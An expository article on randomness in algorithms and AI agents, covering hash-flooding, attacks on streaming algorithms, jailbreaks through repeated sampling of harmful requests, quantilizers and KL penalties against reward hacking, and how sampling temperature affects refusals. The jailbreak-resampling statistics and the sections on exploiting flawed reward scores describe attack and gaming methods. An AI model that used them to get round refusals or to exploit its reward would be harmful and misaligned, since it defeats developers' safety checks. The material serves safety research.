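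Their alternative, SipHash, is a keyed pseudorandom function. An opponent with limited computing power can't use its outputs for some inputs to predict its outputs for others. The opponent can still find collisions by trial and error, but needs to send about n² items to get n of them into one bucket.

Programmers still make mistakes of this kind. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-27209 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, a 2025 version of the web server software Node.js let opponents produce collisions without knowing the seed. *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* (Cheung, 2026) describes another flaw, which the developers fixed in March 2026. Node.js had used no seed when hashing strings that look like whole numbers, so a two-megabyte request could occupy a fast laptop for about half a minute. The software must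 be able to recover these numbers quickly, so the new version scrambles them with secret multipliers instead of a stronger cryptographic function. Cheung argues that this is enough against a remote attacker who can't see the hash values.

### Learning the draw from the answers

A program's correct answers can also reveal its random bits. The restaurant owner who estimated the number of different customers from the smallest hash value was using a *streaming algorithm*, which processes a long sequence with little memory. The usual guarantees for these algorithms assume an oblivious opponent. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) studies an adaptive opponent, who sees the algorithm's latest estimate before choosing each new item and wins if an estimate is ever badly wrong.

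An algorithm by Alon, Matias and Szegedy can measure how far a few addresses dominate a network's traffic by estimating the sum of the squares of each address's packet count. It gives each address a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds that sign to a running total whenever the address sends a packet. The square of the total is the estimate. It is correct on average because the products of different addresses' signs average zero.

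Suppose an opponent can add and remove packets. The opponent repeatedly adds one packet from a new address and removes it unless the estimate rises, which happens only if the new address's sign matches the total's. Once 100 addresses have passed this test, the total is 100 or −100, and the algorithm reports 10,000 instead of the correct answer, 100. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar attack on the practical version, which averages many such totals. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that the algorithm fails even if the opponent can only add packets.

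Woodruff and Zhou also show how an opponent can mislead a program that keeps a random sample of a stream of numbers. The opponent starts with 0.5. It then submits a higher number if the program kept the last one and a lower number if it didn't, always choosing the middle of the remaining range. Every number in the sample is then smaller than every number outside it. If the program keeps a tenth of the stream, the sample's median is at about the 5th percentile of the stream. This attack requires ever more precise numbers, and Ben-Eliezer and colleagues report that random sampling is otherwise quite robust if the sample is slightly larger.

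These failures can happen even when nobody intends harm. For example, people who use a recommendation system choose what to watch from its suggestions, so its later data depend on its earlier random choices.

A deterministic algorithm is immune because it is correct on every sequence, but for many of these problems it needs far more memory. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues instead run several randomized copies and publish a rounded estimate from one of them. When the estimate has to change, the algorithm discards that copy and switches to the next, so the opponent learns about a copy's random bits only once that copy is no longer in use. If items only arrive and never leave, the rounded count can't change very often. Going from one to a million in steps of 10% takes about 145 changes, so 145 copies are enough, and a refined version needs fewer. For counting distinct items, they also give a method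 using a function with a secret key, which needs almost no extra memory but works only if the opponent's computing power is limited.

*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) describes an algorithm that adds random noise when it combines the copies' answers, so that no single copy's random bits have much effect on what the opponent sees. The extra memory then grows only with the square root of the number of changes.

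These methods need much more memory if items can also leave the stream, because the opponent can then make the correct answer rise and fall repeatedly. Woodruff and Zhou report that an algorithm that stores only weighted sums, like the running total above, needs a great deal of memory to withstand an adaptive opponent in that setting. For a long time, nearly all algorithms for streams with deletions were of this type. Woodruff and Zhou's survey also presents a newer algorithm that estimates the sum of squares reliably in this setting with little memory.

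### Trying again

An opponent who learns nothing about the draws can still profit from them by repeating the same request. Suppose an agent gives a harmful answer to a request with probability p, independently each time. It avoids doing so once with probability 1 − p and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the agent gives in on each try with probability p = 0.01, the opponent has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding within 100 tries, and a 95% chance within 300. If the agent always gave the same answer to the same request, the opponent would gain nothing by repeating it. Repetition also helps only when failed tries do the opponent little harm. An attacker who loses something at every meeting with the guard can't simply come back to the gate 100 times.

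Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, 100 times each. They didn't reword the requests or use any other trick, and they kept the temperature at 0.8, a common default. With one sample per request, the model complied with none of them. With 100 samples per request, it complied at least once with about 42% of them, by the researchers' informal reading. The figure was 50% when scored by an automated judge, and 100% under a cruder check that counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, although some of those replies were incoherent.

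Repeated sampling also gives a judge more chances to err. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will flag at least one reply in 63% of harmless sets of 100. The 42% figure is specific to one old model at one temperature, and temperature affects p.

For a single request, the chance that the agent has held out falls exponentially with the number of tries. Across many requests it usually falls more slowly, because p varies. Suppose p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average share of requests still unbroken after k tries is then

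∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1),

or 10% after 9 tries, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. The opponent breaks the easy requests early, and those that remain have smaller and smaller values of p.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For large k, the unbroken share falls in proportion to k^(−b) if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and under mild conditions only then. They checked this against data from attacks that used 159 harmful prompts on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and other models. A model's chance of holding out fell exponentially with the number of tries on each prompt, while the average across prompts usually followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average fell faster. The attacks broke it on every prompt within the permitted number of tries, so it had no group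 of prompts with extremely small p to slow the decline.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to make forecasts. It models p with a Beta(α, β) distribution, which makes the share of requests still unbroken after N tries roughly proportional to N^(−α). If α is 0.4, making ten times as many tries cuts that share to about 40% of its previous value, since 10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.4. An attack that has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 tries should therefore reach 84% after 1,000. In the paper's experiments, such forecasts were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The experiments also showed that testing with one try per request can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken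 it by the fifteenth.

The Beta model assumes that p is never zero, so it predicts that every request will break eventually. A hundred tries are too few to distinguish a p of zero from a p of one in 100,000, so the forecasts become less reliable the further they extend.

Ordinary use also gives rare failures many chances to occur, even without an opponent. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in a million uses, and people use it 10 million times a day, it will cause ten disasters a day on average. Testing can easily miss a rate like that. An agent with a failure rate of 3/n has about a 5% chance of passing n tests without a failure, so passing 10,000 tests can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at the same level of use. Making the agent deterministic would not prevent these failures, because users' inputs differ, but it would let a developer reproduce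 each failure by repeating the input.

### Averaging the noise away

Random noise can protect a secret number, but not if an opponent can ask for it repeatedly and get fresh noise each time. Suppose a hospital reports how many patients have a certain disease, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each answer. The average of k answers has a standard deviation of 10/√k. After 1,600 answers, the standard deviation is 0.25, and rounding the average to the nearest whole number gives the exact count about 95% of the time.

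The remedy is to draw the noise once and keep the result. Úlfar Erlingsson, Vasyl Pihur and Aleksandra Korolova did this in RAPPOR, their 2014 system for collecting statistics from users of Google's Chrome browser, and called it *permanent randomized response*. In a simplified version, the browser answers a sensitive yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. On heads it records the truth, and on tails it records yes or no according to a second toss. The recorded answer is correct 75% of the time. If the browser repeated this every day, 100 reports would contain about 75 yeses from a user whose true answer was yes and about 25 from one whose true answer was no. If it keeps the first result, 100 reports reveal no more than one. Google can still estimate the share x of users whose true answer is yes, because the share who report yes is 0.25 + 0.5x on average.

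A user's fixed answers could identify that user across reports, so RAPPOR also adds fresh noise to each report. An observer who averages the reports removes only the fresh noise, leaving the noise already in the fixed answers.

An agent that draws once has to store the results, and if the truth changes it must draw again, which may reveal the change. It also has to recognize when two differently worded questions are equivalent, or an opponent can average its answers to them.

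An agent can avoid the storage by computing each draw from a secret key and the input, using a function such as SipHash. The same input always produces the same draw, which looks random to anyone without the key. This defeats both averaging and repeated tries with an identical request. But an honest user can't get a second answer by asking again, and anyone who obtains the key can compute every draw. The agent also becomes predictable on any input that an opponent has seen before. A rock-paper-scissors program that received the same input each round would always make the same move. Adding the round number to the input would prevent this, but only by producing a new draw each round. Fixed draws therefore suit an agent whose opponent may repeat requests, but an agent that must avoid being predicted needs new ones.

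### Randomized classifiers

Averaging also defeated a once-popular way of using randomness to defend image classifiers. An opponent can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels very slightly. To find these changes, the opponent calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's scores. In 2017 and 2018, several research groups tried to disrupt this calculation by randomly resizing each image or switching off random parts of the network. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2018 that an opponent can average the calculation over many random draws and find a change that works for most of them. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of classifiers protected by two such defences to zero.

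Keane Lucas and colleagues argued in 2023 that randomness can help a persistent attacker, and advised designers to avoid it where possible. For example, if a randomized filter catches a malicious file 95% of the time, someone who submits it 60 times has a 95% chance of getting it through at least once. A deterministic filter that caught the file once would catch it every time. In the same year, Lucas Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues proved that for any randomized classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust, though it may be a more complicated kind than the designer had planned to use.

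*Randomized smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, has held up better. The program classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the program assigns that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change to the image smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.99, this limit is about 2.3σ. The guarantee holds even if an opponent knows the noise distribution, because it applies to the average over all possible noise, which is a deterministic function of the image. The program uses random copies only to estimate that average.

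## Random choice as a limit on optimization

An agent can have a reason to randomize even when nobody is trying to predict or mislead it. The utility it maximizes may be wrong, and an option may score highest because of the error. People call a version of this problem Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Suppose an agent must choose among 1,000 plans. Of these, 900 are useless, scoring 0 and worth 0. Another 99 are sound, scoring 5 and worth 5. The last plan exploits a flaw in the scoring, and scores 10 but is worth −10. An agent that maximizes the score always picks the last plan, like the program that chose among ten answers by a flawed score. Picking at random would have worked well in that case, but here it yields an average worth of only 0.49 because most of the plans are useless.

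### A charge for leaving the default

One compromise is to start from a default distribution p₀ and charge the agent for moving away from it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, value a distribution p over options x by

F(p) = Σₓ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σₓ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x)).

The second sum is the *KL divergence* of p from p₀, written KL(p‖p₀). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Ortega and Braun interpret the penalty as a measure of the computation needed to narrow down the options. They derive its logarithmic form from a few requirements, chiefly that narrowing the options in two steps must take as much computation as doing it in one.

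To find the best p, define

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σₓ p₀(x) exp(βU(x)).

Taking logarithms gives U(x) = (1/β)[ln(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + ln Z]. Substituting this into the formula for F gives

F(p) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(p‖p*).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is never negative, so F is highest when p = p*. The agent should choose each option with probability proportional to its default probability times exp(βU). If the default is uniform, this is the softmax formula with temperature 1/β. The proof against randomizing doesn't apply because F isn't convex, so a mixture can be worth more than any single option in it.

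When β is 0, the agent keeps to its default, and as β grows, it approaches a maximizer. The results for the thousand plans with a uniform default are as follows.

| β | Chance of the flawed plan | Average score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 6.6% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 59% | 7.8 | −3.9 |
| No charge | 100% | 10 | −10 |

A moderate β does best. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general version of this, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some objective and some strength of optimization will do better than the best policy chosen with no information, however little information the designer can give about what is valuable. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that strength. The agent's own scores don't help either, since in the table they keep rising while the true worth falls.

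Developers use the same kind of penalty when they train language models with human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model to maximize the predicted reward minus a multiple of its KL divergence from the original model. Papers on this training usually call the multiplier β, but it is the inverse of Ortega and Braun's β. Lowering the sampling temperature after training differs from reducing this penalty, because a lower temperature also exaggerates the original model's existing preferences.

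### Robustness to changes in the reward

If the default is uniform over n options, the KL divergence is ln n minus the entropy, so the penalty works like an entropy bonus. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* trains agents with such a bonus. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that reward plus entropy equals the lowest average reward an adversary could give the agent by choosing from a certain set of similar reward functions.

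One of their examples has two options with rewards of 2 and 1. An adversary who knows the agent's odds can lower these rewards by d₁ and d₂, as long as exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) is at most 2. An agent that always picks the first option can be sure of only 2 − ln 2, or about 1.31. The softmax agent picks it 73% of the time and can be sure of an average of 1.62. If nobody changes the rewards, the softmax agent earns an average of 1.73, while the agent that always picks the first option earns 2.

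Eysenbach and Levine also tested trained agents. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a puck to a goal, an agent trained in the ordinary way learned one fixed route, while an agent trained with the entropy bonus learned many. When they put an obstacle in the way, the ordinary agent almost always hit it, but the agent trained with the bonus often got round it. In a task that required fitting a peg into a hole, only the agent trained with the bonus still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the worst direction. Neither agent could cope with larger shifts.

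But the guarantee covers an odd set of errors. In the two-option example, the adversary can lower one reward only by raising the other. Such a set excludes the error in the thousand-plan example, where one plan is worth 20 less than its score and the other scores are correct. Widening the set to include that error lowers the guarantee to about −4.6 at β = 0.5, which is worse than choosing a plan at random. Eysenbach and Levine add that robustness requires a fairly large entropy bonus. Their guarantee against changes in how the environment behaves also requires training on a more pessimistic reward, which can be hard to calculate.

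### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit, the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution γ, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

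The quantilizer divides the base probability of each action in the top fraction by q, and never takes the others. (If an action straddles the boundary, only part of its probability counts.) Its probability Q(a) of taking action a is therefore never more than γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Then

Σₐ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ γ(a)c(a).

Expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This holds for every possible c, so the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

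Suppose q is 0.01 and the base distribution gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a million. In the worst case, that action has the highest score. The quantilizer then takes it once in 10,000 choices, while a maximizer takes it every time. If the disaster does a million units of harm, the expected harm per choice is 1 for the base distribution, 100 for the quantilizer and a million for the maximizer.

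With the thousand plans and q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks among the 99 sound plans and the flawed one, and averages 4.85, far above the softmax agent's 2.0. Raising the flawed plan's score also doesn't make the quantilizer more likely to pick it. If the score rose from 10 to 20, the softmax agent with β = 0.5 would pick that plan 91% of the time instead of 6.6%, while the quantilizer would still pick it 1% of the time.

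No other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. If a policy took some action a with a probability above γ(a)/q, all the harm might come from that action, and the bound would fail. Every policy that meets the bound must therefore keep each action's probability at or below this cap. Under that constraint, expected utility is highest when the highest-scoring actions get as much probability as the cap allows.

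The cap is also why the agent has to randomize. An agent that always takes one action multiplies that action's base probability, γ(a), by 1/γ(a), which may be very large. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that if the actions form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so any deterministic choice could do unlimited harm. The draw doesn't need to be secret, though, because the flaw in the score doesn't depend on which action is drawn.

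*Best-of-n* sampling, a common way of using language models, gives a similar guarantee. A program draws n replies and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The program can only keep a reply it has drawn, so each reply is at most n times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and the bound gets weaker as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) observes that best-of-n can be exploited when the reward model is accurate only on typical replies, and proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual ones.

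### Where the bound falls short

A bound of 100 times the base distribution's harm is useful only if that harm is small. If people themselves cause a disaster in 1% of cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause one every time. Handing its decisions to a maximizer could also be an effective way for a quantilizer to get a high score. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer will avoid this if it is very unlikely under the base distribution.

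Even a base distribution with good average results may be unsafe, because benefits can hide harms. Carey splits an action's true value into the explicit score U and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution and is never above c, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

E[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q,

where E[U] is the quantilizer's expected score. With q = 0.01 and k = 0.02, the second term is 2. If c is 0, the third term vanishes, but if c is 1, it is 99. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, and hidden harms have none either, quantilizers have no guarantee at all, and only imitating the base distribution does. This is a serious restriction for an agent whose ordinary actions can have large and unpredictable effects in both directions.

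Repeated choices weaken the protection further. A quantilizer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a disastrous action on each choice has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 10,000 choices, compared with 1% for the base distribution. The increase can be much greater if a disaster requires several steps. Suppose it takes three, and the base distribution takes each one independently with probability 1/1,000, so the disaster happens once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately might take each with probability 1/10, causing the disaster once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the whole sequence in a single draw would limit the risk to one in ten million, but the agent would have to rank complete plans before it starts, and it would get much less benefit from each step.

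Carey's experiments were only partly encouraging. He trained agents on three games with flawed scores, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. The maximizers exploited the flaw in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. In one game, a hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, and the maximizer learned to lean forward and fall over. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only game where the guarantee should have applied. The theory didn't hold exactly because the agents had only a sample of demonstrations and learned to copy the best of them imperfectly.

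### When a small KL divergence allows a huge error

The KL divergence is an average, so a limit on it is weaker than a cap on each action's probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from its base distribution. Another policy could take a disastrous action that has a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution 38% of the time and still have a slightly smaller KL divergence than the quantilizer.

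The difference is greatest when scores have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach any average score with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Suppose the original model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. One policy raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, and otherwise behaves as before. This adds about 15 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A second policy instead raises the chance of a score above a million to 1 in 100,000, which also adds about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If the extreme scores are errors, neither policy is any more useful than the original model.

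If the tail were light, for example if the chance of scoring above t were exp(−t), both changes would have a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that reducing the KL penalty can raise true utility without limit if true utility has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They doubt that errors are independent in practice.

Choosing at random among the options above a high threshold doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of the chosen options returns to that of the original model as the threshold rises. Lowering a quantilizer's q raises the threshold in this way. The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds for each q, but past a certain point, lowering q further loosens the bound without any benefit.

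It is uncertain whether this happens in real training. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and training would not necessarily find the policies used in the proof. Developers can rule out this failure by limiting the reward to a fixed range, but this creates a new error when extreme results matter. If a trading program already gets the minimum reward for a large loss, it has no reason to prefer that loss to a huge one.

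Recent work replaces the KL divergence with measures that penalize large increases in probability more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the *Rényi divergence* of order α,

(1/(α − 1)) ln Σₓ p(x)^α p₀(x)^(1−α),

for α above 1. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio p(x)/p₀(x), and capping it at ln(1/q) gives the quantilizer's constraint. The two policies in the example above have divergences of about 11.5 and 18.4 at order 2, so the more extreme policy now pays more instead of less. The best policy under a limit of order 2 ignores every option below some score and weights the rest by how far they exceed it, whereas softmax weights them exponentially.

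Zhang and colleagues prove that such a limit keeps the average score bounded for a broad family of heavy tails. They also trained a small Qwen model on rewards they had made heavy-tailed. With higher orders, the training reward tracked a stronger reward model's scores more steadily than with the KL penalty. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary reward models have heavy tails, and a bounded score can still be wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies a closely related penalty without further training, by randomly accepting or rejecting replies the model has already produced.

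### Whether the limit is worth its price

Researchers disagree about whether to limit optimization at all. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training never meets its objective exactly, so strong optimization will plausibly turn against the developer's interests however carefully the developer specifies the goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, objects that such limits restrict all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts, and doesn't expect the safety benefit to justify the drawbacks. Marklund and colleagues accept that limits reduce what an agent can achieve, and suggest having the agent keep learning people's preferences while it works.

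How much value a quantilizer gives up depends on how common good options are under the base distribution. Almost a tenth of the thousand plans were sound, and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 gave up only 0.15 compared with always choosing a sound plan. But suppose the agent seeks a cure that a human researcher would propose once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would propose it at most once in ten million. Making the cure likely would require a q of about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow a billion times the base distribution's harm.

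## Sampling temperature in deployed models

Most deployed language models randomize over tokens, whereas a quantilizer randomizes over whole actions. The sampling temperature sets how random each token choice is. A decision usually takes many tokens, so changing the temperature can affect the decision far more or far less than it affects any one token, and sometimes in the opposite direction to what the user wants.

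### Tokens and decisions

Suppose a model receives a harmful request. Its first token can be one that starts complying, with probability 0.4, or any of three that start refusing, with probability 0.2 each, and it always continues as it began. At temperature 1 it refuses 60% of the time. A developer who lowered the temperature to make refusal more certain would make it less likely, because the most likely single token is the one that starts complying. The model complies 57% of the time at temperature 0.5 and always complies under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature to 2 would cut compliance to 32%.

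Small differences also add up over a long reply. Suppose that at temperature 1 the leading token has a probability of 99.9% at every step, with one alternative. A reply of 1,000 tokens then matches the greedy reply word for word 37% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it matches 99.9% of the time. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so all the later probabilities can change.

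Most tokens affect only the wording of a reply, but a few send it in a new direction and can change the decision. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a way to look for these tokens. The model writes one reply, then a program finds the points where the model was least confident and samples several new continuations from those points.

Random sampling can vary a model's reasoning without changing its final answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) sampled three replies to each problem at temperature 0.6. On one reasoning test, a small DeepSeek model gave the same answer all three times on 93% of the problems, and the paper concluded that the model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B was less consistent on mathematics, giving the same answer all three times on 75% of the problems. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) found no significant difference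 in Gemini 3 Pro's performance at temperatures of 0.1, 0.55 and 1.

A temperature that looks harmless in a short conversation may be too high for a long task, because an agent that issues hundreds of commands has many more chances to go wrong. If each command has a 1% chance of ruining the task, the agent gets through 200 of them only 13% of the time. Halving that risk raises its chance of success to 37%.

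### Temperatures above 1

The softmax formula gives every token a nonzero probability, and a large vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens that make no sense at a given point. Suppose each of these scores 20 points below the one sensible token. At temperature 1, the model picks a senseless token about once in 5,000 draws. This rises to 14% of draws at temperature 1.5 and 82% at temperature 2.

Many programs therefore discard unlikely tokens before the draw. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, temperature and these cut-offs only change the probabilities, and the random number is used in the final selection. A common rule called *top-p* keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a share p, such as 90%. In the example, it keeps only the sensible token at temperature 1. At temperature 2, that token has 18% of the probability, so top-p must also keep about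 88,000 senseless ones to reach 90%.

In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that raising the temperature of language models from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens that top-p kept from 2 to about 90,000. They then tested three Qwen3.5 models as coding agents on 100 software problems. At temperature 2, the three models solved none of the problems with top-p, but solved 46, 62 and 53 with another sampling rule, *top-nσ*. At temperature 1, the choice of rule made little difference.

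Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score. Changing the temperature scales the standard deviation and the gaps between scores by the same factor, so the rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature. With n set to 1, it usually keeps just one token. The agents that worked at temperature 2 were therefore choosing greedily at most steps, and the high temperature affected only the remaining steps.

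The same temperature setting can also have quite different effects in two programs, depending on whether they apply the temperature or the cut-off first. The popular programs vLLM and SGLang apply the temperature first, while llama.cpp applies the cut-off first by default. With the cut-off first, three of the rules that Roush and colleagues tested no longer collapsed at high temperatures.

Sampling temperature can also cause more errors on long inputs, because they make models less certain. Roush and colleagues hid short values in novels and asked models to find them. The entropy of the answer's first token rose from 0.02 with 8,000 tokens of text to 0.37 with a million. With a million tokens and a temperature of 1.5, models found 59% of the values using top-p and 75% using top-nσ.

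### Why greedy decoding gets stuck

Reasoning models can also have trouble at temperature zero, or greedy decoding, where they often repeat themselves endlessly. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a mathematics competition and counted a reply as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. The small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy replies, while the larger model that had produced its training examples looped in only 4%.

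A simplified task explains part of the difference between greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 1. In the training examples, the writer takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start the other 30%. Suppose the model can't distinguish the correct step from four other possible steps. Its best prediction is then 14% for each of the five steps and 30% for going back. Going back is now the most likely single action, so under greedy decoding the model does it every time, even though the training examples usually moved forward. At temperature 1, it has a 14% chance of taking the correct step on each attempt. In addition, the more often a model has repeated a passage, the higher the probability it assigns to repeating it again.

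Raising the temperature mostly removes the loops, but the small model still writes longer replies than its teacher because it assigns too little probability to the correct step. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. Their account fits Jaynes's view that randomness substitutes for knowledge, since a model that had learned the examples perfectly would not need randomness to avoid loops.

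Developers usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). In a test for *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), moving a heavily compressed Qwen3-32B from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 reduced the share of replies that looped from 28.8% to 18.0% and raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The same change did not help a compressed model a quarter of the size, which looped almost every time at either setting.

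### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

On a real server, greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same prompt, though in theory the reply should always be the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

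The differences start with rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model computes its scores from very long sums, and the chip splits each sum into parts that it can compute in parallel.

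Thinking Machines Lab found that replies vary mainly because the number of requests that the server processes together changes. The unpredictable order in which the chip finishes those parts isn't the main cause. A chip that repeats exactly the same calculation gets exactly the same answer. But a busy server handles many users' requests in one *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits the sums, which changes the scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, that can be enough to swap them, and the rest of the reply follows from the new token.

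The remedy is to split the sums the same way for every batch size. With that change, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the model ran slower. In a separate test, a server took 42 seconds instead of 26 to answer 1,000 short requests. The developers of SGLang have since added a deterministic mode based on this work, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

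Agents magnify these differences. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), pairs of runs by one Qwen3-32B agent first diverged at a median of token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature zero. Even at temperature zero, some runs of the same task then used different strategies, and one succeeded where another failed.

This leftover variation is a poor way to randomize decisions, so a developer who wants an unpredictable agent needs a proper random source. The variation changes the output only where two tokens nearly tie, and nobody can set its odds. An opponent might also influence it by sending the server more requests. A developer who wants a repeatable agent has to remove it.

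### What happens to refusals

Most of the direct evidence on temperature and safety is about refusals. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, on 876 harmful requests. Each model replied to every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests whose five replies at a given temperature didn't all get the same label.

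| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The figures at temperature zero come partly from the batch effects described above and partly from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. The labels also make the models look less stable than they are on the most important question, whether they fully help, because many flips are between a refusal and partial help. Across all 20 settings, an average of 24.9% of requests got more than one label, which falls to 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal.

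A model's responses seem to vary most where its training gave it no clear rule. With Llama 3.1 8B, about 89% of requests for copyrighted text had unstable results across the 20 settings, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did.

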